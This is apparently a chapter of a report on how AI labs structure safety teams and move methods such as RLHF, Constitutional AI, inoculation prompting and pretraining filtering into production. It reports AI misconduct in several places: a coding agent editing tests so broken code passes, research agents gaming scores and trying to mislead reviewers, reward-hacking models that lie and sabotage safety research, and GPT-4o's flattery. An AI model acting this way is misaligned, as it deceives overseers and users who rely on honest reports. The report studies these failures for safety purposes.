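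The office's workload is growing. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* counts more than 450 sensitive-use reviews between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly a quarter of all cases since 2019. Over the same year, the company reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. To handle this volume, it has employees answer a few factual questions about their product, then automatically sends them the requirements for its level of risk. The counts measure how much work reaches the reviewers but not how often a review changes a product.

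One of the sensitive-use cases was Copilot Cowork, an agent that sends e-mail and manages calendars. The central reviewers and Microsoft's AI Red Team identified the main risks, including hidden instructions in outside content, and the product team ran its own tests for them. The agent now needs the user's explicit approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user already gave permission in the original request. Microsoft released Cowork to a limited group in late March 2026 and to customers generally in June. Microsoft's account mentions no disagreement, so it only shows how the system works when the central teams and the product team want roughly the same thing.

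The number of people involved is harder to interpret. Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) reports that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI in May 2023, but only 129 did so full time. The total effort was equal to about 150 full-time jobs if the other 220 or so spent a tenth of their time on it, and about 240 if they spent half.

A year later Microsoft reported 400 people working on responsible AI, more than half of them full time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Boosts Responsible AI Team From 350 to 400 Personnel* (2024). *Who's Actually Working on Safe AI at Microsoft?* (2024), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, estimated that this was at most about 4% of Microsoft's AI workforce. The estimate is rough because it assumed 300 full-time jobs and used an outside count of AI staff from the year before.

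### The team Microsoft removed

Microsoft also used to have an Ethics and Society team, which helped designers apply the company's principles to products. A former employee recalled that people would read the central office's principles and say, "I don't know how this applies," according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. The team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganization in October 2022 left about seven, and in March 2023 Microsoft laid them off.

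Microsoft presented this as a move toward embedding staff in other teams, saying it had transferred members of the team to user research and design groups, where their expertise would be closer to the products. Meyer (2023) noted in *Microsoft’s A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* that the company also told reporters its product teams had more people accountable for applying the principles.

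John Montgomery, the vice president in charge, gave another reason in a recorded October 2022 meeting. He told the team that much of it had to move because Scott and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, were putting very high pressure on staff to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Scott also co-chairs the Responsible AI Council, so a product team's dispute can reach executives who are above both sides but have a strong interest in the launch.

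The Ethics and Society team had recently been in such a dispute over Bing Image Creator, a tool that makes pictures from text. The team warned in a 2022 memo that the tool could imitate living artists so well that its images were almost impossible to tell from their originals. It suggested blocking artists' names from users' requests or setting up a marketplace for the artists' work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in several test countries. Microsoft said it had changed the tool before launch in response to the memo. Both statements can be true if the company made other changes, but the public record doesn't show what they were or who chose them.

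After the layoff, Microsoft still had a hub-and-spoke structure, with a central office and champions, but it had lost a group that turned general rules into specific designs. Executives can cut parts of a hybrid organization fairly easily because the other parts make any one part look unnecessary. They can justify cutting the center by saying that product teams now do the work, or justify cutting staff in product teams by saying that the center still provides oversight.

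### Security groups and their champions

Microsoft modeled its responsible AI system partly on its earlier work in security. Its Security Development Lifecycle is a set of security requirements that product teams have had to follow since 2004. In the original version, the central security team gave each product team an adviser and carried out a final review before release. Product engineers did most of the work in between, such as threat modeling.

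The lifecycle now covers AI. In 2026 Microsoft reported new practices for agents, including threat modeling, logging and reliable ways to shut them down, and said that more than 3,000 engineers had attended workshops on these practices. An existing process like this one helps AI safety staff because engineers already have to complete it before they can ship, so staff can introduce a new safety requirement without a separate campaign.

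The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), a long-running survey of other companies, records which of nearly 130 security activities each one carries out. The latest edition, BSIMM16, covers 111 organizations, according to Digital IT News' *Black Duck Releases BSIMM16 on AI and Compliance Shifts in AppSec*. Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* describes what companies do and doesn't prescribe one structure for all of them.

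According to InformIT, all 30 companies in BSIMM2, the survey's 2010 edition, said their program's success depended on having a central group, and the median group had 13 people. *Exploring the Shift* explains that some companies also have a "satellite" of developers, architects and testers who act as security champions in their own teams. By 2021, the 128 companies in the survey had more than 3,000 people in central groups and another 6,000 champions, according to TechBeacon's *BSIMM12 is here*.

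Synopsys reported that BSIMM15 counted 11,100 security professionals helping 270,000 developers, or about one for every 24. At that ratio, a lab with 400 engineers would have about 17 safety specialists. But the ratio reflects how many security professionals companies have chosen to pay for, which may be too few.

Companies with champions tend to score higher on the survey. Black Duck reports that 13 of the 15 highest-scoring companies in BSIMM11 had champions programs, with an average of 269 people in each. In BSIMM14, companies with a champions program scored 25% higher on average than those without one, according to Synopsys. But the score counts security activities and doesn't measure how many break-ins they prevent. A company that can spare 269 people for a champions program probably also has the resources for many of the other activities, so the champions may not explain the difference.

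In the latest edition, Black Duck also reports that more mature programs are replacing occasional classes for all developers with continuous training that fits each person's role and daily work. This suits a hub-and-spoke arrangement, because the central team can prepare the material and a champion can show colleagues how it applies to the code they are working on.

### Privacy officers

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, found support for a similar structure when they interviewed corporate privacy officers. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) summarizes their advice. A company should get privacy onto the board's agenda, which helps secure money and attention, and have a privacy head who works across departments. It should also build expertise inside the business units and make privacy part of how they already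 work.

This structure combines the early knowledge of embedded staff with the authority of a senior head. However, Bamberger and Mulligan chose many of their interviewees because others in the field considered them leaders. These people can describe a successful program well, but they also have a reason to think a company needs a strong privacy head. Companies that used the same structure and failed would be less likely to appear in the interviews.

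Bamberger and Mulligan also found that vague privacy laws could increase these professionals' influence, because companies had to rely on them to decide what the laws required. The same may be true of a lab's internal standard. If the central team turns it into a checklist of 60 items, a product manager can complete it without consulting the local specialist. A broader rule requires the specialist's judgment, but specialists in different teams may interpret it differently, so the central team has to compare their decisions from time to time.

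### Fear of a "super team"

Participants in an April 2026 workshop expressed a similar preference in a different field. In *Developing a Roadmap to an AI-first Organization*, Kjellberg, Basu and colleagues (2026) asked 40 people at a company with about 20,000 employees how it should introduce AI agents into programming. The company makes embedded software, which runs inside machines and devices. The workshop covered the productive use of agents, not safety teams, but the participants faced the same choice about where to put scarce experts.

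Some participants wanted a central team to set standards and provide shared infrastructure. Others worried that it would become "a kind of super team for AI" and leave everyone else behind. But if every team built its own agents, they would duplicate each other's work and end up with incompatible systems. The participants generally preferred central standards combined with an "AI ambassador" in each team. One suggested a central group that would join a team for a while to help it, then move on.

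The participants saw a problem with their own solution. One called teams with part-time roles "good in theory" but very hard to manage when a project has urgent work. The 40 participants were mainly managers, software architects, product owners and scrum masters (who run a team's working process). Ordinary programmers, who would probably do much of the ambassadors' work, were not one of the main groups. Kjellberg and colleagues asked experienced staff what they expected from a change that hadn't happened yet, so the study doesn't show whether the arrangement works.

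### How the links fail

Many champions have another full-time job. Suppose an engineer gets 10% of the week, or four hours, to be the safety champion for a team with eight active projects. That leaves half an hour per project each week, which is enough to read a summary but not to test a model. In the month before a launch, the engineer's manager needs those four hours for other work. The lab still lists the engineer as a champion, so the central team may think someone is reviewing the projects.

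Specialists with two managers can also get conflicting orders. The central head might ask one to test every agent against a new standard by Friday, while the product lead asks for the launch documents by Thursday. The matrix studies give some reason to let both managers influence pay, but they don't show whose deadline should come first. Without a rule, the specialist will usually satisfy the manager who sits nearer, in most cases the product lead. The two managers could agree on a fixed split of the specialist's time, such as three days for the product team and two for the center, and name one executive to settle any conflict the same day.

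The central team's most serious weakness is that it learns mainly from what local staff send. At the embedded-software company, an AI agent that was supposed to fix faulty code instead changed the tests so that the code would pass. One participant thought the company's team had noticed only because it still had very good developers. A central team couldn't have learned of this from a form showing that all tests had passed.

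When a division refers no cases, its products may be safe, its champion may be overworked, or its manager may discourage referrals. The central team can't tell which from the number of referrals alone. Microsoft's questionnaire has a related weakness because the employees who answer it also want to release the product, although Microsoft says it has added quality checks. The company has also updated its whistleblower policy to cover concerns about AI, so employees can report them without going through their champion or division lead.

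Sampling the cases that stayed within a team can help detect capture, and it would also help find missed referrals. Suppose 2% of these cases should have gone to the center. If reviewers sample 50, their chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With 150 cases, the chance rises to about 95%. Reviewing that many is a lot of work for a small central team, but reviewers can save time by taking more of the sample from divisions that rarely refer anything.

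### Volunteers and paid specialists

A lab can staff safety positions in its other teams with engineers who volunteer part-time or with full-time specialists whom the central safety team employs and assigns to those teams. With ten salaries to spend, it could hire ten specialists or free 100 volunteers for a tenth of their time.

| | Part-time volunteer | Full-time specialist paid by the center |
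|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the product | Excellent, because they help build it | Limited at the start of each posting |
| Knowledge of safety | Basic training and advice from the center | Deep, with colleagues who keep it current |
| Time available before a launch | Often falls sharply | Mostly stays the same |
| Who sets their pay | The manager whose launch they might delay | The head of safety |
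| Teams that ten salaries can cover | About 100 | About 10 |

One hundred volunteers who each spend 200 hours a year on safety provide the same 20,000 hours as ten specialists who each work 2,000, but the volunteers use more of those hours for training. If everyone needs 40 hours of training, the volunteers have 160 useful hours each, or 16,000 in total, while the specialists have 1,960 each, or 19,600 in total. If deadlines then take away half of the volunteers' safety time, each volunteer has only 60 useful hours left, and their total falls to 6,000.

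Volunteers still cover more of the company. A hundred people spread across it will notice odd behavior in places that ten specialists never visit, and noticing it takes little time. But volunteers are badly placed to lead a long dispute, because their own manager can end it by giving them other work. Specialists are better placed to lead one, though they can still adopt the priorities of the team they sit with, so they need rotation or outside review like any other embedded staff.

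A lab with 30 teams might post full-time safety specialists to the five that train its most capable models and rely on volunteers in the other 25. Each volunteer would need a few protected hours a week and the right to call in a specialist without asking their manager. The central team would have to keep some specialists free to answer those calls, because volunteers will soon stop referring problems if nobody responds.

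## How safety techniques move into ordinary model training

A safety specialist assigned to a model team can bring a technique along, but most safety techniques still never become part of an ordinary training run. The main exception is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which safety researchers developed and which was later used to train ChatGPT and most of the assistants that followed.

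### From experiment to routine

A technique goes through roughly six steps on the way:

1. Safety researchers get it to work on a small model or a simple task.
2. They show that it still works on a model close to the lab's best one, which takes far more compute.
3. Someone fits it to the tools that training engineers already use.
4. The researchers hand over their code and data, along with what they know about how the method goes wrong.
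5. A production team becomes the owner. It repairs the code and decides how to use the method on each new model.
6. The new owner changes the method for its own purposes, which may differ from the safety team's.

Isolated teams often get stuck at the third step, when nobody has engineers to spare. The problem in the last two steps is that a technique's inventors have little say in how it is used once a production team owns it, which is also when it affects the most people.

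### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a reward. This is easy to define if the goal is a high score in a video game, but nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) learned the reward from people's choices instead. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of an Atari game or a simulated robot and picked the better clip. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that predicts what people will prefer.

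If the reward model gives clip A a total reward of *r*(A) and clip B a total of *r*(B), its predicted chance that a person will choose A is

*e*^*r*(A) / (*e*^*r*(A) + *e*^*r*(B)).

If options A and B have equal predicted rewards, the predicted chance that a person chooses A is 50%. The chance rises to about 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to about 88% if it is higher by 2. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit the choices people made, while the game-playing program or robot learns to earn as much predicted reward as it can.

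"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) describes training AI systems with contractors' judgments about which of two short video clips showed better behavior. Each comparison took a contractor three to five seconds. Most of the tasks required between 30 minutes and five hours of this work, and about an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The technique's move from safety research into ordinary model training started with this small result. The paper had six authors from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's safety team.

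Moving the method to language models took longer than Christiano had hoped. He tried a prototype in mid-2017, but it did not look good enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving started a larger team for this work at OpenAI in 2018 and had to build much of the infrastructure. Christiano later took over the team, which improved the method until it seemed ready for production.

### InstructGPT

The demonstration at scale used GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, so it might respond to a question with more questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's own. They trained GPT-3 on the written answers, trained a reward model on the rankings, and then used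 reinforcement learning to maximize the average value of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log(*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*₀(*y*|*x*)).

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer and *r* is the reward. *π*(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model now gives that answer, and *π*₀(*y*|*x*) is the same probability before reinforcement learning began. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. Without it, training would push the model toward strange answers that the reward model overrates, because the reward model only estimates what people like.

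Suppose the reward model gives 3 to a padded answer and 2 to a plain one. Training has made the padded answer 40 times as likely as it was at the start, while the plain one is as likely as before. The penalty is *β* times the natural logarithm of this ratio, which is about 3.7 for the padded answer and 0 for the plain one. If *β* is 0.2, the padded answer scores 3 − 0.74 = 2.26, which is still higher than the plain answer's 2, but if *β* is 0.3, it scores only 1.89.

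The resulting models were called InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The smaller model's advantage came from training on what people wanted from an answer, not from greater knowledge. When the two models were the same size, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when the researchers gave GPT-3 a carefully written prompt. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often on tasks restricted to the text provided (21% against 41%). It was no less biased than GPT-3.

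At first the training made the model worse at some standard language tests. Ouyang and colleagues call this kind of loss an "alignment tax", and they removed much of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning. The main runs for the largest model took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that InstructGPT models were now the default for developers using the company's models. This was the first time OpenAI had applied its alignment research to a product. OpenAI wrote that the alignment tax mattered because techniques that make models worse at tasks people care about are "less likely to be adopted in practice".

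### Who owned the method

The method changed hands several times at OpenAI.

| Period | Group | Its work on RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Safety team, with DeepMind | Games and simulated robots |
| 2018–2020 | Language-model team under Irving, then Christiano | Early versions for language models |
| 2021–2022 | Alignment team under Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike | InstructGPT |
| 2022 | Reinforcement learning team under John Schulman | ChatGPT |
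| 2022–2024 | Post-training team, with Schulman as co-leader | Models for ChatGPT and outside developers |
| 2025 | Post-Training team | Further research and use in products |

According to Christiano, some members of his safety team began applying its results to products, and that effort became a separate team under Lowe. Schulman came to the work from outside the safety team. He told UC Berkeley's Manke that he decided to "jump on the bandwagon" around the time GPT-3 finished training, because he saw the potential of the safety team's research. His Stanford HAI biography lists his post-training job. By May 2025, a group within Post-Training was responsible for "advancing the frontier of RLHF", according to the job advertisement *Research Scientist, Science of Post Training*.

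RLHF's original developers were by then working on its weaknesses. Leike told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that his team did not think RLHF would scale to much more capable systems, which was one reason for creating the Superalignment team. A production team has less reason to worry about this if RLHF works on the model it has to ship.

The new owners also used rewards for other purposes. The training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings behind GPT-4o's flattery used the same basic idea with a different source of feedback. A more recent OpenAI job advertisement, *Agent Post-Training, Personality*, describes a team that builds "the training signal" for the company's agents, covering coding and computer use as well as factuality and calibrated reasoning. The same tools now train a model to be useful and to be honest, so a safety researcher who wants to change a reward has to persuade people who are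 also judged on how well the agent writes code.

### Three later methods

Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues described in December 2022, replaced some human labeling with model feedback. The model drafts an answer to a harmful request, criticizes the draft using a written principle, and revises it. The researchers train the model on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of answers using similar principles, and the researchers use its choices to train the reward model. People still compared answers for helpfulness, but they no longer had to label thousands of harmful ones.

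Constitutional AI was easy for Anthropic to adopt because the company already had the tools for RLHF and only had to change where the comparisons came from. In tests with human raters, the new models were less harmful than models trained on human feedback alone, and they more often explained why they would not help instead of evading the question. It also helped that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several other cofounders co-wrote the paper. The company soon used the method for its Claude models.

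OpenAI's safety researchers introduced deliberative alignment in December 2024. They gave a reasoning model the text of the company's safety rules and had it work out answers that referred to them. A second model selected the best examples. The researchers then trained the model on these examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so that it learned to recall them. After that, they trained it further with reinforcement learning.

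OpenAI used the method for its new o-series reasoning models. It suited them because they already wrote out their thoughts before answering, and it needed no human-written answers. The o1 model resisted jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards) better than GPT-4o, while refusing fewer harmless requests. In a 2025 experiment with Apollo Research, similar training reduced hidden rule-breaking by the o3 model from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. That drop may overstate the improvement, because the trained model also recognized more often that it was being tested.

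In inoculation prompting, researchers tell the model during training that it may cheat, so that cheating does not teach it to be dishonest in general. In one experiment Anthropic describes, researchers trained a model on examples of cheating on coding tests, using prompts that asked it to cheat. The model did not learn to cheat without being asked.

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and colleagues tried this in reinforcement learning. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to lie and to sabotage safety research. Changing a line in the training prompt to permit the cheating reduced this wider misbehavior by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated on almost every task. Anthropic said it had started using the technique to train Claude. The technique is easy for a training team to adopt because it needs no new data or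 infrastructure, and it is a good example of a standalone team changing how a lab trains its models.

### Fixes found by AI agents

AI agents can now do much of the early work on safety techniques. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduced failures such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with little human help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a larger study of ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and privacy violations.

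For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix an open model with roughly two to seven billion parameters. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, checked the scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours in total. The agents shared their results, but they could not see the test questions or train the model on answers from a stronger model.

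Three to five tests measured each failure. The score on a test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents had to maximize the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, while an ordinary average would give it 60%. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

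According to Anthropic, the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model on a test the agents had no information about. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after about six hours on average. The researchers had up to eight hours but could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The difference in cost may matter more than who won, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher $150. A safety team could use agents to try many ideas and save its own time for judging them.

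Small open models are far from production models, so Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

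Anthropic calculated that the agent's method was about 15,000 times more efficient than the company's production procedure. That figure overstates the agent's advantage, because the agent worked directly on the audit that produced the score and had only ten failures to fix, while Anthropic's full training has to deal with many more.

### What production would still need

The agent working on Opus 4.8 could only create training data, which would make its work fairly easy to hand over. Engineers can add 2,400 examples to an existing training run, while a new training algorithm might take weeks to build in. The agents in the main study also wrote a short paper on each method before seeing its results, and a monitor checked the paper against the code, so a production engineer would at least know what the method was supposed to do.

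The training team would first have to find out when in training to apply the fix. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive the large amount of reinforcement learning on other tasks that a commercial model normally gets. Later training may undo the fix if the team applies it early, but applying it last may damage something the model has just learned. Someone has to try both on the real model, using scarce compute.

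The tests for side effects would also have to be much broader. A lead who ships a coding agent will want to know how the fix affects long programming jobs, tool use and speed. Fixing one safety problem can also make another worse, so the Opus experiment treated all ten problems together.

Someone outside the project should repeat the result, because the agents sometimes cheated. Monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents made training data that imitated the tests or tried to mislead the reviewer. Only one of the 39 attempts ranked in the top three for the failure it was meant to fix, and none became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues warn that future agents may hide their cheating better.

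Honest mistakes could be harder to find. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research can contain systematic errors and still convince both people and AI agents, leaving a lab confident in a model it has failed to align. The risk is smaller for the ten failures, which researchers already had tests for, than for a failure that nobody has learned to measure. An agent also has no score to improve when the failure can't be measured.

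The next model will have different weaknesses, so the production team would also need to name an owner to rerun the tests and decide whether the 2,400 examples still help.

### What adoption proves

RLHF is probably the greatest influence any safety team has had on how labs train their models. It became standard across the industry, and hundreds of millions of people use models trained with it. Supporters of this view can add that safety researchers did the work years before there was a product that could use it.

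Skeptics reply that labs adopt a method when it improves their products and drop the safety aims that customers won't pay for. InstructGPT partly supports this view. During training, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness first even when a user asked for something harmful, and left the harder choices for later work. InstructGPT also wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be as biased as possible, because it had become better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

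Some critics argue that RLHF did harm by making AI more profitable and so speeding up a dangerous race. Christiano replied in early 2023 that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have tried the basic solution, and that more ambitious proposals reuse the same parts. He also thought companies would have developed RLHF anyway once they needed it. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

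One critic thought this was far too low and estimated that ChatGPT alone had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, much of it because of RLHF. Christiano gave more credit to the free, convenient chat interface and thought that training on good sample conversations would have worked almost as well as RLHF.

The evidence on that point is mixed. Schulman also told Manke that ChatGPT caught on because it was easier to use than earlier models of similar quality. But in Ouyang and colleagues' tests, contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a model trained only on sample answers, so training on human comparisons seems to have helped considerably.

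If companies would soon have invented RLHF themselves, as Christiano's defense assumes, the safety team did less harm by inventing it but also deserves less credit for its benefits. The remaining credit is for the time it gained for work on the next problem. Christiano did not want people to treat every advance in RLHF as an advance in alignment.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the word "safetywashing" for presenting a gain in ability as a gain in safety. In *Safetywashing*, they offer a way to tell the two apart by checking whether safety tests measure anything beyond general ability. They combined the results of standard ability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models, then calculated how closely the results of each safety test correlated with that score.

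| Test | What it measures | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral rules | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, as people would judge it | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behavior in text adventures | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |

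For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of about 68% with each other. A lab could therefore improve on the first three tests just by training a bigger model. More capable models did worse on sycophancy, however, so ordinary progress was not going to fix it. Commercial pressure might not have fixed it either, since many users enjoy flattery.

These correlations do not establish whether RLHF itself improved safety. Ouyang and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, but they compared models of the same size that had started from the same pretraining, so greater scale can't explain the gains they found. Ren and colleagues similarly note that one measure of calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) can be useful for comparing techniques on one model but misleading for comparing different models. Their chat models also date from 2024 or earlier, and newer training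 may have changed the pattern.

Product value helps safety techniques get adopted, as the skeptics say, but labs adopted the later methods for other reasons too. Anthropic adopted inoculation prompting, which no customer had asked for, because it took almost no extra effort. Labs train models to refuse dangerous requests even though refusals can annoy users, partly because a scandal would also hurt business.

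Safety methods are hard to move into ordinary training when they cost a lot and improve nothing a customer can see. OpenAI, for example, made monitoring of reinforcement learning a requirement only after the Hugging Face attack.

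## Safety work during training versus review at the end

Monitoring a training run lets a lab catch problems while the model is still changing. Reviewing a finished model before launch requires a different kind of organization.

Safety work during training needs people inside the training team. Outsiders can carry out a launch review, since they need only the model, enough time and good tests. But by then the release date is usually set and deep problems are hard to fix.

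### Deming's advice on inspection

Factories faced the same choice. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese manufacturers from 1950, included among his 14 points for managers the advice to stop depending on inspection to achieve quality. By the time an inspector finds a bad part, the company has already paid to make it and must pay again to repair or replace it. Deming wanted managers to fix the process that produced the bad parts. He also warned that a second inspector can make things worse, because each relies on the other.

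Deming still thought inspection was sometimes worth the money, and he gave a rule for deciding when. Let *p* be the share of parts that are faulty, *k*₁ the cost of inspecting one part, and *k*₂ the cost of letting a faulty part through. The company should inspect every part if *p* is greater than *k*₁/*k*₂, and none if it is smaller. If inspection costs $1 and a missed fault costs $50, the company should inspect every part when more than 2% are faulty.

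An AI lab can use the same reasoning, even though it releases a few models instead of thousands of identical parts. Suppose a launch review costs $2 million and a serious flaw that reaches the public costs $200 million. The review is worth its cost if the chance of such a flaw is above 1%, assuming the reviewers would find it. If they would find only one such flaw in ten, the chance has to be above 10%. Deming's rule therefore supports keeping a launch review only if the review is good at finding what the training team missed.

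### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

The best experiments on early safety work concern pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that never reads about a dangerous subject stays ignorant of it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. To avoid working with real weapons information, they used harmless facts related to biological threats.

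Their filter first searched each document for listed terms such as "pathogen". Over 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier, a model trained to sort text, could then check the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. For the main part of pretraining, the researchers skipped this second check and removed every flagged document, 8.4% of the total. For one of their models, they used the classifier in the final part of pretraining, which reduced the share of documents removed in that part from 9.4% to 5.0%.

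The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two tests of the removed knowledge, and their general knowledge did not suffer. The researchers then tried to restore the removed knowledge by training the models on the missing material, an attack that matters most for models that anyone can download and change. Safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps, but the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Even harmless extra training on Wikipedia text quickly undid the best of the safeguards added after pretraining, while the filtered models still lacked the removed knowledge.

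The classifier used an estimated 0.83% of the computing needed to train the model. On a pretraining run that costs $100 million, that would be about $830,000. If a safety specialist points out a missing topic before the run, the lab can fix the filter for a small part of that sum. At launch review, an equivalent fix would require another $100 million run. This strongly supports having a safety specialist on the data team.

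The experiment was limited to small models with no training as chatbots, and it tested them only with multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that anyone able to run 10,000 steps of training could easily run more. Good training data might be harder to get, since the public dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make.

### Teaching a model about harm

Filtering works less well when the aim is to change how a model behaves. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of web text. They scored each text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and tried several ways of handling the harmful ones. After pretraining, they gave every model ordinary safety training, then trained it on school mathematics, as a customer might, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

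| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after the mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus harmful text rewritten to explain the dangers | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusing harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus lessons on why such requests are wrong | 20.0% |
| The same, plus warning tags on harmful text | About 8% |

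The tags also let the researchers steer the finished model. As it wrote an answer, their software dropped continuations that seemed likely to lead to a warning tag. When they added tags only after pretraining, about 30% of harmful requests still succeeded.

Before the mathematics training, hardly any harmful requests succeeded with any of the models, so they all looked almost equally safe. A launch review at that point would have passed the weakest model as readily as the strongest. Reviewers could have found the difference if they had thought to train a copy of each model on something harmless and test it again.

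Removing harmful text helped in one experiment and hurt in the other. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because filtering affects knowledge and behavior differently. A model can't easily work out precise scientific facts it has never read. But it doesn't need rare knowledge to comply with a harmful request or write something cruel, and it may need to have seen harmful text to recognize what to refuse. This explanation fits both results, though nobody has tested it directly.

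### When to start

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same data methods and model size to test whether introducing safety material earlier is always better. They trained each model on 600 billion tokens. Three models trained only on safe text until the rewritten text, refusals and other safety material were introduced, which happened at the start for one, after 20% of the tokens for another, and after 60% for the third. A fourth model trained only on safe text throughout.

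When the models generated text in the ordinary way, starting safety interventions 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining gave the safest results straight after pretraining, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. When the researchers used the warning tags to steer the answers, starting the interventions at the beginning worked best. An early start did no obvious damage to general ability and made the models less likely to refuse harmless requests.

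The models that started later also saw less safety material in total, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. Still, the best time to introduce the material depends on how the lab will run the finished model, which another team may decide months later. Someone therefore has to get the data and deployment teams to settle this before pretraining starts.

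Early safety work can be easy to add to an existing process. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic text to an ordinary pretraining mix, which required no new algorithm. It found that the added text complemented later training and had only a marginal effect on general ability.

Other methods applied during training can fail. O'Brien and colleagues also trained their models on false biology in the last part of pretraining. They expected this to make dangerous facts harder to learn, but it often improved the models' scores on tests of those facts. A data team can't assume that a sensible idea will work, and it may need several expensive attempts to find out whether it does.

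### What late fixes do better

A model trained without a dangerous fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The models trained on filtered data did well. Circuit breaking, which is applied after pretraining and disrupts a model's internal activity on a chosen subject, made the models much worse at using the passage. Combining the two methods gave the best protection across the attacks, but no defense they tried withstood extra training and a supplied passage together.

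Safety measures added late can also treat users differently. Filtering training data removes knowledge for everyone, including a vaccine researcher with a good reason to ask. A company that runs its model on its own computers could instead let trusted users connect the model to a restricted database. OpenAI similarly gives vetted security and life-science researchers access to stronger abilities than the public gets.

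Safeguards added after training can also be updated faster. If users discover a new way around a model's safeguards on Tuesday, engineers might update the software that blocks harmful requests by Friday, while changing the pretraining data would help only the next model.

Finally, reviewers test all the changes together. A safety specialist may correctly approve five changes to a model's training one at a time and still miss a problem that appears only when the lab combines them.

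### Flattery in April 2025

In May 2025, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* why a GPT-4o update had made the model flatter its users. Several changes had each looked beneficial, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward that had kept flattery under control.

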